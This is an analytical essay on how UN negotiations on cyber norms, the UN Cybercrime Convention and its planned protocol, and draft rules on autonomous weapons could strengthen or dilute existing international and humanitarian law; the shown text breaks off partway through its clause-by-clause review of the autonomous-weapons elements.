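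An exchange like this is uneven, even though each side loses a citation. One of the lost documents had the support of Russia and its co-sponsors, while the other came from a conference of governments that had adopted it without a vote. Suppose a draft contains a sentence on protecting hospitals that nearly every state accepts, and a government adds a proposal for a treaty that most states oppose. The opponents ask the chair to delete the proposal, and its sponsor agrees on condition that the sentence on hospitals is deleted too. The sponsor has given up something it was never likely to get, and it can make the same proposal again the following year without losing anything.

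### The group on law and the checklist

The proposed group on law shows the harm more directly, because this time governments that defend existing law objected. Global Partners Digital reports that European states and the United States worried that such a group would be used to propose a treaty. African states replied that creating a space for discussion would not decide its outcome. After the adoption without a vote, Egypt similarly said that its interest in discussing the law did not mean it had already settled on a binding instrument.

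Egypt's argument seems stronger. Anyone can propose a treaty in the plenary, so leaving out the group did not prevent such proposals. It did remove a setting where lawyers could have spent several days on questions such as how IHL protects a hospital's patient records. The law remains on the plenary's agenda, and the Arab Group said it would ask for a special round table, so the discussion loses only time and depth. Still, the prospect of a treaty led supporters of existing law to give up a forum for applying it.

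The checklist sets out practical steps, some national and some cooperative, that governments could take to carry out voluntary norms they have already accepted. Because those norms are voluntary, leaving the checklist unadopted did not weaken binding law. Under earlier drafts, states would have adopted it. Russia objected to the checklist, while France and others wanted to delete two paragraphs on developing new norms. In the adopted text, states agreed to keep discussing the checklist "with a view to its finalization" and agreed that they could develop new norms while implementing the old ones. Pytlak thinks a compromise between these two points was likely. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* also reports that the wording on new norms was softened and that states kept the checklist but did not adopt it.

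Some changes favoured existing law. In a requirement on how states handle commercial hacking tools, Rev. 1 had replaced "consistent with international law" with the vaguer "for lawful purposes", which a government could read as meaning its own statutes. The adopted report restored international law as the standard. In paragraph 15, on the use of ICTs in conflicts, the chair dropped the word "exclusively" from a call for peaceful use and added a reference to international law. Cuba, Iran and China had wanted to keep the call for exclusively peaceful use. Their opponents thought it ignored that armies already use computer operations, and left civilians no better protected from them.

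### What the missing words change in law

The deletions change almost nothing legally, because the report is not a treaty. The group also reaffirmed all the earlier consensus reports, so what states agreed before 2025 still stands even where the new text doesn't repeat it. El Salvador regretted that the final report no longer named health, energy, water and other sectors as critical infrastructure, but the 2024 report still lists them.

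Earlier reports could not have endorsed the Red Cross resolution, because states adopted it three months after the group's 2024 report. The 2025 report was the first chance to add it to the agreed record of the cyber talks, and states left it out. The resolution keeps whatever authority it had as a non-binding text that nobody voted against. But a diplomat who cites it in the Global Mechanism cannot say that the forum's founding report endorses it, and another delegation can reply that states considered including it and did not.

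Deleting the test for the use of force created a similar problem. The Charter's ban on force still covers a computer operation that blows up a dam. But a government accused of a less obvious attack might now argue that states tried to agree on a test and failed. The argument is weak, because deleting a sentence from a working group's report does not determine what the Charter means. Still, no government could have made it before someone proposed the sentence. Opponents of nuclear weapons faced a stronger version of this problem before the International Court of Justice in 1996.

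Governments also weakened the text in their statements about it. In the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Russia repeats that existing law does not apply automatically, and Cuba repeats its objection to IHL. Both had just joined the consensus on a report that reaffirms existing obligations and quotes the 2021 experts on IHL. A state's acceptance of a rule is weaker evidence of custom if the state qualifies it the same day.

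Russia also described the development of new binding norms as an agreed focus of the Global Mechanism, but the report only notes that states might consider such obligations if appropriate. In 2021, the first OEWG mentioned additional binding obligations as one of several ideas that not all states had agreed on. Later reports repeated the possibility, and the 2025 report both quotes the 2021 passage and restates the idea. This repetition did not commit states to new obligations, but it gave the proposal a permanent place on the agenda. The Red Cross resolution started with broader support but never gained a permanent place there.

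Global Partners Digital blames governments that say they are committed to international law, and asks what they will do in treaty talks if they would not insist on agreed language here. Part of the criticism fails because the central reaffirmation is still in the report. Insisting on the language that was dropped would have put the permanent forum at risk. Egypt's main priority was to avoid competing initiatives or a gap between the old forum and the new one. Australia called the law section one of its two major disappointments but accepted the package anyway. Because the citation had no binding force, giving it up once was probably sensible. It would be less sensible to make another such concession in every report.

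### The eleven norms

Existing law can also lose authority through words that negotiators add. The 2015 cyber GGE recommended eleven voluntary norms, in paragraph 13 of its report, and every later UN cyber report has built on them. They ask states to:

- cooperate to keep ICTs stable and prevent harmful practices
- consider all relevant information when an incident occurs, including the difficulty of attributing it
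- not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts
- help one another to prosecute terrorists and criminals
- respect human rights online
- not damage another country's critical infrastructure
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from states whose infrastructure is under attack
- keep supply chains secure
- report software flaws responsibly
- not harm emergency computer response teams, or use their own to attack others

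Some of these voluntary norms go beyond general international law. For instance, no general rule requires a government to report a software flaw, so a norm on reporting flaws is a gain. Others overlap with binding duties. Parties to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect free expression and privacy whether or not they follow a voluntary norm on human rights.

Under one of the eleven norms, a state "should not" conduct or knowingly support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Such activity is already forbidden, and because the experts phrased the norm as advice, a hasty reader could mistake the prohibition itself for advice.

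### Due diligence and the Corfu Channel judgment

The norm on territory had a binding model in the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. Mines in Albania's part of the channel had damaged British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. No treaty on minelaying applied, so the judges relied on general principles, including every state's duty regarding the use of its territory. International lawyers now usually discuss this duty as due diligence.

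| Element | Corfu Channel judgment, 1949 | Norm 13(c), 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | "every State's obligation" | "States should" |
| Knowledge | "not to allow knowingly" | "not knowingly allow" |
| Place | "its territory to be used" | "their territory to be used" |
| Acts covered | "for acts contrary to the rights of other States" | "for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs" |

The two sentences differ at the beginning and the end, but their middles are nearly identical, which suggests that the experts were working from the judgment.

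Early on, the wording changed from "obligation" to "should". Suppose a criminal gang uses a server in country A to lock the computers of a hospital in country B. B sends A the server's address, but A's police, who could switch it off in an hour, do nothing for a month. If A has a legal duty to act, B can demand that A stop the breach and pay compensation, and may take countermeasures, such as withholding a payment it owes A under a treaty. If A is subject only to a non-binding norm, B can protest, expel diplomats or cut off voluntary aid, but it must keep meeting its own obligations to A.

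The Court's phrase at the end of the sentence covers a private person's act if it infringes another state's rights. "Internationally wrongful act" is a narrower technical term for conduct that international law attributes to a state and that breaches one of that state's obligations. The gang is not a state, so on a literal reading the norm does not cover the hospital case. The 2021 experts tried to fix this by explaining that a state should not let another state *or a non-state actor* use its territory for such acts. They expected a state that learns of such an act to take reasonable and feasible steps within its capacity, but not to monitor all traffic.

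This is dilution only if the duty already applied to computer networks, and governments disagree about that. The Netherlands and Japan have published positions that treat due diligence as a legal obligation in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that such a rule has formed. Their position has some merit, because Albania kept close watch over the narrow Corfu Channel, while a cyberattack may cross networks in a dozen countries whose governments see nothing unusual.

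But in 2021 Britain argued that because states had called this a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Six years earlier, experts from twenty countries had chosen the word "should" so that all of them could sign, including those that doubted the duty. Britain treated that compromise as evidence that the duty was not yet law.

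In paragraph 33 of the 2025 report, as in 2021, states reaffirm that norms "do not replace or alter" their obligations or rights under international law. This rules out any claim that norm 13(c) repealed the Corfu Channel rule. It is less useful against Britain's argument, because it preserves only existing obligations and Britain denies that this one exists. A clause that named the duty and left open how far it extends to networks would have protected it better, but the states that doubt the duty would probably have refused it.

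In the 2025 drafts, due diligence moved between law and advice. The Zero Draft suggested an in-depth study of states' "due diligence obligations", but Gafoor cut this from Rev. 1. The adopted report lists due diligence as a topic for discussion in its section on law, while its section on norms repeats 13(c), which uses "should". The report does not include the working definition that Niger requested.

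Russia wants to fix the weakness of voluntary norms by making them binding. This is a fair argument for norms that go beyond existing law, because a country whose emergency response team is attacked may want a legal claim, which a voluntary norm does not provide. Even a successful claim may go unpaid for a long time, though. Albania ignored the Corfu Channel award of about £844,000 for decades and settled only in the 1990s.

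If a norm overlaps with an existing duty, a treaty could do harm by presenting that duty as new. Country A could then say that it was free to leave the gang's server running until the treaty entered into force, and that it remains free if it never joins. Negotiators can prevent this by choosing a verb that acknowledges the existing duty. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, states "confirm" that genocide is a crime, rather than declaring it one from then on, and undertake to prevent and punish it.

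## The UN Cybercrime Convention and its planned protocol

While the cyber working groups in New York produced non-binding reports, another UN committee wrote the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia proposed the treaty and now cites it as proof that existing law has gaps. But the treaty contains few of the offences Russia wanted, and much of its text comes from an older European convention that Russia has always refused to join.

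### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Members must criminalize nine kinds of conduct, including hacking, computer fraud, child abuse images and commercial copyright infringement. They must also empower their police to preserve data, order companies to hand it over and intercept traffic, and must help with one another's investigations. Countries outside Europe may join by invitation. According to Meduza, the convention has 82 members, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

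Article 15 sets conditions on the police powers. Each member's law must adequately protect human rights, including the rights that member has accepted under the European Convention on Human Rights and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and must keep police measures proportionate. Where appropriate for the power, the law must also provide for supervision by a judge or another independent body and limit how long a measure lasts. If no other treaty governs a request for help, Article 27 lets a state refuse when it considers the offence political.

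Russia helped to draft the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it. It said it objected to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if a person with the right to disclose the data agrees. If Russia joined, for example, Polish police could copy emails from a server in Moscow with the consent of a witness in Warsaw who owned the account. Russia regards such access as a threat to its sovereignty.

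Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, replied in Just Security in 2025 that G8 ministers, including Russia's, had already agreed on this rule in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia stayed out because it had little interest in effective cooperation and because most members rejected its idea that governments should control the information their citizens see. Seger is not a neutral source, but Russia's later proposals fit what he wrote about control of information.

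### Russia's draft and the text that replaced it

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start talks on a global treaty, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Russia had introduced the resolution, and in July 2021 it submitted a complete draft treaty with more than twenty offences. Many resembled offences in the Budapest Convention, but others concerned what people write online, including "incitement to subversive or armed activities", extremism and the justification of Nazism or genocide.

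The extremism offence covered material that called for unlawful acts motivated by political, ideological, social, racial or religious hatred. The 1966 Covenant already requires its parties to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Russia's version was wider because it included political hatred and calls for nonviolent unlawful acts. In a country that bans street protests, it might have covered a post urging people to march against the ruling party, which the Covenant generally protects. A treaty containing this offence would have obliged every party to punish some speech that the Covenant requires its own parties to protect.

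Russia lost its lead in the negotiations early. OCCRP's *Russia Slips from Center Stage as UN Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations Forge Ahead*, on the third round of talks in 2022, quotes a Mexican official who felt the Russians recognised that they were "not leading this conversation". The state news agency TASS reported that by August 2023 the Russian delegation was insisting that provisions on terrorism, extremism and Nazism "be returned to the text". Negotiators left them out of the final treaty, whose main offences are hacking and related acts, computer forgery, theft and fraud, child abuse material, the grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

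Cuba regretted that the list left out terrorism, hate messages and the use of technology to overthrow the state. Seger credits a coalition, mostly of states aligned with the Budapest Convention, that held out for a narrow criminal justice treaty. The core provisions on offences, police powers and cooperation copy Budapest's. He notes that interest in joining Budapest grew considerably during the talks, so if Russia had hoped to make the older convention obsolete, the attempt backfired.

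Russia secured a UN treaty and some of the wording it wanted. The treaty refers to an "information and communications technology system" where the Budapest Convention refers to a "computer system". In *The final call*, a briefing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, Walker and Oliveira (2024) fear that the broader term could extend the treaty to offences about content, such as social media posts. The change seems unlikely to matter much in court, because the treaty defines the new term much as Budapest defined the old one.

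### The safeguards compared

Four parts of the UN treaty matter most for existing human rights law.

| Subject | Budapest Convention, 2001 | UN Convention, 2024 | Covenant, 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General human rights rule | Mentioned in the preamble only | Article 6: no reading that permits suppression of rights | Article 5: no reading that allows limits beyond those in the Covenant |
| Police powers | Adequate protection of rights, with the Covenant named; proportionality; independent supervision | Protection in line with each state's own obligations; proportionality; independent review and a remedy | No arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy; a remedy for violations |
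| Crimes for which states share electronic evidence | Any crime | The treaty's own offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | No rule |
| Refusing to help | Political offences; harm to essential interests | Persecution, including for political opinions; harm to essential interests | No specific rule |

Article 6 is the strongest addition. The United Nations negotiating text of 2022 required only that states carry out the treaty in accordance with human rights law. Walker and Oliveira trace the article's second paragraph, which begins "Nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as permitting suppression of human rights", to a proposal that Canada made on behalf of 66 states and the European Union. Because of this paragraph, a government accused of jailing a critic cannot easily argue that the newer and more specific treaty allowed it. The Budapest Convention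 has no equivalent article. The Covenant is stricter, since it also prohibits limiting a right too far without suppressing it altogether.

The paragraph's main weakness is its closing reference to "applicable" human rights law. Saudi Arabia has never joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China has signed but not ratified it, so neither is bound by its articles on privacy and expression. For them, Article 6 refers to customary international law and any other treaties they have accepted. Walker and Oliveira would have preferred an explicit reference to the Covenant as a baseline.

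Article 24, on police powers, follows Budapest closely. It drops the requirement that protection be "adequate", along with the names of the two human rights treaties, and ties judicial review and remedies to each state's domestic law. But it adds the right to an effective remedy, and it requires a state to apply the same safeguards when it collects evidence for a foreign government as it would at home. A state that belongs to both Budapest and the Covenant loses nothing, because its older duties continue, while a state that belongs to neither would gain a treaty duty to keep police surveillance proportionate.

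The rules on sharing evidence caused more alarm because they cover any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each government sets its own sentences. Since 2022 Russian law has punished false information about the armed forces with up to fifteen years in prison. Russia could not get an offence of that kind into the treaty, but if Russia and Canada both ratify, Russia could cite the treaty when it asks Canada for the contents of a Russian blogger's email account.

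Canada could refuse by arguing that the blogger's posts are not a crime in Canada, that helping would harm its essential interests, or that it has substantial grounds for believing that Russia wants to punish the blogger for a political opinion. The treaty's extradition article is narrower and covers only the treaty's own offences. Members of the Budapest Convention help one another with electronic evidence of *any* crime, so on paper the UN treaty is more restrained. The objection is really to which states can join, since Budapest's members chose whom to invite, while the UN treaty is open to every state, including those that jail bloggers.

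New Zealand proposed the persecution ground for refusal in Article 40(22) during the last phase of the talks. Costa Rica had also proposed, unsuccessfully, a ground for political offences like the one in the Budapest Convention. That ground would have let Canada refuse a request about a crime such as sedition, which is political by nature, based on the charge alone. Under Article 40(22), Canada needs evidence of the other government's purpose.

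Article 40(22) also permits states to refuse assistance but does not require them to. If two governments are both willing to pursue an exile, only Articles 6 and 24 and the states' other human rights duties constrain them.

### The votes of August 2024

On the afternoon of 8 August 2024, the committee's chair, Algerian diplomat Faouzia Mebarki, asked whether states were ready to adopt the text by consensus. Iran objected and, over the next few hours, asked for votes on deleting seven provisions. Digital Watch's *Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024), an automatic transcript, gives the results.

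| Provision that Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), no suppression of rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 14(1), "and without right" in the offence on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3), option to limit that offence to real children or visual material | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Article 16(1), "and without right" in the offence on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
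| Article 16(3), option on images of people under 18 but over the age of consent | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24, conditions on police powers | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22), refusal because of persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia said a technical fault had kept its vote on Article 24 from registering and asked the secretariat to add it to the ten. India, Venezuela, Syria and North Korea joined Russia in voting to delete Article 6(2), according to the news report *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*. A few days earlier, Russia had complained that the treaty was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards".

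On child abuse material, Iran said the words "without right" made no sense because nobody can have a right to such images. The words exempt people such as police officers who hold the images as evidence. On human rights, Iran had argued in early 2024 that the UN's 2003 convention against corruption mentions no human rights treaties and that agreements on crime normally leave the subject out. The session notes of GI-TOC (2024), the organisation that published Walker and Oliveira's briefing, list Russia, China, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia among the states that agreed.

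The argument has some force for Article 6, since human rights law binds states whether or not a crime treaty repeats it. It is much weaker for Article 24. Judicial review and time limits on surveillance are conditions on powers that the treaty itself creates, and deleting them would have left those powers in place without the conditions. Only eleven states, including Russia, were willing to delete them. Iran also called Article 40(22) a new precedent in legal assistance, but the 1997 UN treaty on terrorist bombings has a nearly identical clause.

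Iran lost partly because of the committee's rules. The General Assembly had allowed the committee to adopt text by a two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus had failed. An objecting state therefore had to ask for a vote and win it, whereas in the cyber working group one firm objection could threaten a sentence on humanitarian law.

Iran also questioned which side needed a two-thirds majority. It suggested that whoever had proposed the disputed words should have to win a vote to keep them, whereas Mebarki required Iran to win a vote to remove them. Her ruling changed the outcome only for Article 14(3), which had 94 votes and would have needed 97 under Iran's reading. Article 6(2) had the support of 102 of the 125 states that voted for or against, and the other two human rights provisions also had well over two-thirds.

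The committee then approved the whole treaty without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's *Draft report* (2024) records. Russia joined the consensus but dissociated itself from the title, which contains the word "cybercrime". The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, also without a vote.

These votes are better evidence of what governments wanted than anything from the cyber reports, where a chair removed passages after private consultations. They probably also strengthened the safeguards, because a court interpreting Article 6 can now see that states considered removing its second paragraph and voted against it by more than four to one.

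### A licence for repression or a useful compromise

Even after Iran's defeat, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called the final text "nothing to celebrate" and urged states to vote against it in the General Assembly. Critics worry most about how the treaty will work in practice. Walker and Oliveira point out that the planned training covers ways to track and collect data but includes almost nothing on judicial oversight or handling personal data. The treaty does not require states to set up a review of how members use it. Under a rule copied from the Budapest Convention, governments may also order internet companies to keep an interception secret, so the person under surveillance may never learn enough to complain.

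The Council of Europe's *United Nations treaty on cybercrime agreed by the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024) calls the UN treaty "an important achievement", although it competes to some extent with the Council's own convention. An EU document published by EU Monitor describes the treaty as compatible with existing instruments. Jamaica, speaking for the 14 members of the Caribbean Community, wanted a framework for obtaining evidence across borders and help with investigations for small states. Walker and Oliveira themselves consider the human rights provisions a step forward from earlier criminal justice treaties, and Seger expects them to set a precedent for future ones.

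Both sides describe the text fairly accurately but disagree about how governments will use it. Repressive governments could already exchange data about dissidents without a treaty. The treaty makes such exchanges look respectable and gives these governments a claim to help from countries that store much of the world's data. Officials in those countries may receive hundreds of improper requests, worded as ordinary fraud or extortion cases, and would have to recognize and refuse them. Seger expects Russia to misuse the treaty this way, as he says it has misused others, for instance by accusing foreign technology companies of fraud or money laundering to get at their assets.

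The Covenant's protections have not changed. A state that uses the UN treaty to persecute a journalist still breaks the Covenant's articles on privacy and expression, and the treaty's Article 6 makes this harder to excuse. Existing law is more likely to weaken later and gradually, if states get used to granting requests they should refuse and nobody outside government can see them doing it.

### The protocol

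In the final weeks of the talks, states that wanted a longer list of crimes accepted a short one, partly because the General Assembly's resolution would also order negotiations on a protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". Ecuador, South Africa, Vanuatu and others thought it premature to add to an untested treaty. The protocol talks nevertheless begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

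The treaty has 96 signatures. Three countries, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam, have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members have signed, but the United States has not (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

Russia submitted a full draft protocol in June 2026. Many of the offences it lists are familiar from 2021, including terrorism, extremism, the rehabilitation of Nazism, public disorder, drug and arms trafficking, and pushing people to suicide. Newer ones include the criminal use of AI. Russian diplomat Grigory Lukyantsev justified the protocol by saying that criminals and extremists increasingly recruit young people online. He also described the existing treaty as a legal basis for states to protect their "information space", an idea that recurs in Russia's proposals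 but does not appear in the adopted text.

Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, note that the Russian draft has a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts committed with digital technology that cause substantial harm. Governments would decide for themselves what is unlawful, so they could use the catch-all to cover most of the speech offences that negotiators rejected.

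Several of the harms on the list are real, and Russia's case is strongest on crimes such as arms trafficking. But Article 4 of the convention already requires states to treat offences under other UN treaties they have joined, such as those on drugs and organised crime, as crimes when committed online. States can also share evidence of any serious crime. A protocol would therefore add most on subjects such as extremism, for which no UN treaty has an agreed definition. If it followed the usual UN pattern, its offences would also count as offences under the main convention. If Canada joined the protocol, Russia could then ask it to extradite the blogger as well as hand over the emails, though Canada could still refuse.

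China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. The convention already covers fraud such as a fake video call that tricks a clerk into transferring money, whatever software produced it. The new offence could also cover a fake video that mocks a president, though the Covenant generally protects satire. Unless the offence required some specific harm, it would mainly affect videos like this.

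The United States questions whether states need a protocol at all, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient, then whether other international frameworks leave a genuine gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Brazil supports a protocol and wants to address violence against women and children that technology makes easier, but would leave out offences that lack broad agreement. These positions put the burden of proof on whoever claims a gap, as Cameroon did in the cyber security talks.

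The protocol could also affect the safeguards, even if nobody proposes to amend them. Article 24 places conditions on the police powers in the same chapter of the convention. Russia's accompanying proposals include electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. If the protocol created such powers, it would need its own version of Article 24 or an explicit link to the existing one. Negotiators would then have to bargain again over wording that 110 states voted to keep. In an earlier document, on the website of its embassy in Bangladesh, Russia expected the protocol to contain only offences.

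The convention's rules provide some protection. The conference of its member states may consider a protocol only once the convention has 60 members, and if consensus fails, adoption takes two-thirds of the states voting. Mexico had wanted the convention itself to require 60 ratifications to take effect, which Walker and Oliveira describe as a way to involve more states before any protocol was approved.

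But only members can vote on a protocol, which creates a dilemma for governments with doubts about the treaty. At most 25 states voted to delete a human rights safeguard in 2024, while more than 100 voted to keep it. In a conference of 60 members, 40 votes would be enough to adopt a protocol. If the states that defended the safeguards stay out because they consider the treaty too dangerous, they leave the vote on its protocol to governments that worry less about its dangers.

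### Russia's reservations

Russia plans to ratify its own treaty with reservations, statements by which a state declines to accept particular provisions. Meduza reported in August 2026 that the treaty would go to the Russian parliament by the end of the year, and that the extent of the reservations was still unknown.

Russia's past objections suggest some candidates. In July 2024 the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text repeated the "outdated Budapest Convention", and that Article 27 could let one state reach data stored in another. The article lets authorities order a person in their territory to hand over data that the person controls, and it does not require the data to be in the same country. Authorities in Hanoi might order a visiting employee of a Russian company to hand over files on a server in Moscow. Russia made a similar objection to the Budapest Convention. Russian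 prosecutors have drafted a law that would stop the country's internet companies from fulfilling certain foreign requests.

A state may not make a reservation that defeats a treaty's object and purpose, and other governments can object to a reservation. If Russia tried to exclude Article 24, which it voted to delete, many governments would probably object. Even a valid reservation would leave Russia's duties under the Covenant unchanged, but it could make cooperation lopsided, with Russia requesting data from other countries while its own companies withheld theirs.

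### Who may watch

Companies and human rights groups could attend and speak during the negotiations, and Walker and Oliveira praise the negotiating committee for its openness. States have not agreed to allow the same access to the conference that will oversee the treaty. In January 2026 they failed to reach consensus on the conference's rules of procedure, particularly Rules 16 and 17, which cover participants from outside government. Mexico offered a compromise that became the basis for further talks, most of which have been informal and hard for outsiders to follow.

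According to Anjum and Abdalla, states disagree over how long an organisation's accreditation should last, when it may speak, and whether it may refer to the situation in a particular country. The last point matters most for the safeguards. If a group learned that one government had used the treaty to obtain a journalist's messages from another, a strict rule would let it describe the danger in general terms but not name either government. Requests for evidence are usually confidential, so other delegations might have no other way of learning of the case.

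## Draft rules on autonomous weapons and the laws of war

Almost no government in the Geneva talks argues that autonomous weapons are outside existing law. More than 100 states still want new binding rules for them, while the United States, Russia and Israel reply that international humanitarian law (IHL) is enough. Russia, which asks for a treaty in the cyber talks, is one of the main military powers resisting one here. Loose drafting is therefore a bigger danger to existing law in Geneva than claims that the law has a gap. Diplomats there have spent three years writing down what IHL requires of autonomous weapons. If they write a duty with a weaker verb or an extra condition, an army can later cite the weaker version.

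### What IHL already requires

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones over a valley to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. Each drone compares its camera images with stored profiles and attacks whatever matches, without human approval. The commander has chosen the kind of target, but not the individual vehicles or the moment of attack. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users of such weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

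The rule of distinction allows commanders to attack only fighters and military objectives. It also forbids any weapon that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. If autonomous drones can't tell a tracked excavator from a tank, it is unlawful to use them in a valley full of building sites, even if they work well in an empty desert.

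Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Before launching an autonomous drone, a commander has to make this forecast for every place it might strike. This is easy if the drone will fly for half an hour over an open plain. Over six hours, a tank may park beside a clinic or refugees may enter the area, and the forecast becomes guesswork. Much of the Geneva draft therefore concerns limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate.

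The commander must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify that targets are military, choosing weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and stopping an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. A pilot can do some of this in the last few seconds, but with the drones nearly all of it has to happen before launch or in software.

The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol does not bind the United States, Israel or Türkiye, which never joined. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires such reviews, though the United States carries them out as a matter of policy. Software complicates the review, because an update can change what a weapon attacks after lawyers have approved it.

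A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and individuals can be tried for war crimes, but responsibility is where the law on autonomous weapons is least clear. If a soldier honestly and reasonably mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, lawyers usually find no violation. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, governments have not settled whether to judge the attack by what the commander believed at launch or by how often the software fails. It may also be impossible to convict the commander, since most war crimes require intent or something close to it, and the commander did not mean to hit a bus. These uncertainties are a good argument for more specific rules, but the existing rules still apply.

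### The draft elements, clause by clause

The GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) was tasked with agreeing on "elements" that a future instrument might contain, and had no mandate to write a treaty. It began 2026 with the 18 December version of its *Rolling text* (2025). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued another version in June, a draft report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report a day or two later.

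The table compares the December text with the changes made by September. The September column draws on the chair's explanations to delegates and a Japanese news report about the adopted text, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A clause "sharpens" the law if it specifies how an existing rule applies to these weapons, and "qualifies" it if it adds a condition to an existing duty or states the duty with a weaker verb.

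| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Compared with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening | Excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing | Sets the scope, creates no duty |
| Reach of IHL | IHL applies "regardless of the technology used" | Reference to technology removed | Repeats |
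| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Use prohibited | General principles of IHL confirmed | Repeats |
| Unpredictable effects | Use prohibited if effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" | No specific ban on unpredictable weapons | Sharpens |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Mostly adds |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Sharpens |
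| Time, area and scale | States should limit them | Appropriate limits | Sharpens |
| Type of target | "Military objects" only | Restriction gone by July | Adds |
| Switching off | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction and the like | Only as far as possible | Adds, but could qualify the duty to stop an attack |
| Legal review | States "should" review | States "must", according to their own obligations | December wording qualifies, September wording repeats |
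| Biased data and over-reliance on machines | States should prevent them as much as possible | Kept | Adds |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Kept | Repeats |

The definition determines which weapons the other clauses cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On this reading, if officers identify a particular enemy formation and decide when to strike it, the attack falls outside the definition. If they choose only a class of targets, as with the twenty drones, and the system decides which vehicles belong to it, the definition applies. IHL still covers both attacks, but an army might infer that an attack outside the definition needs less care.

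Removing the reference to technology looks odd in a text meant to confirm that IHL applies to a new technology. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that not all rules are equally applicable, since some concern specific weapons. That is true, because a rule on marking minefields has nothing to do with drones. But the drafters could have written that the *general* rules apply regardless of technology, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996. Nobody in Geneva opposed that proposition, so the deletion probably does little harm there. But the sentence would have helped a diplomat in New York answer Russia's claims about cyberspace.

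The chair took more care to protect existing law in the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. Some delegations refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair told them that replacing it with "should" "risks watering down existing obligations", and he deleted the paragraph. This avoided the problem that "should" created for the UN cyber norm on the use of territory. The deletion also left out little existing law, since IHL regulates the use of weapons much more than their manufacture. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected future talks to return to the issue.

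The clause on predictability changed several times. The December text would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. By July, a further clause required systems to be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as traceable and explainable. During the September session, the chair removed the word "adequate" as too vague and added that a weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation, according to a United Nations transcript. At another meeting, a delegation replied that what mattered was for a system to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable to inform human judgement, according to the transcript of that meeting. The delegation had a point, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, and a qualifier might have saved the clause.

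According to the ICRC's later paper, as reported by 日本時事新聞, the group could not agree on the content of the prohibitions and restrictions and only confirmed general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not appear in the final text. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard words such as "predictable" as agreed terms of IHL. Their objection to the wording is fair, but it is weaker against the underlying idea, because an attacker who cannot anticipate where a weapon will strike cannot apply distinction or proportionality.

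Reordering the phrase on the human role to "control and human judgement" made it somewhat less clear, because a reader could take the control to be a computer's. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to keep "human" attached to both judgement and control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control.

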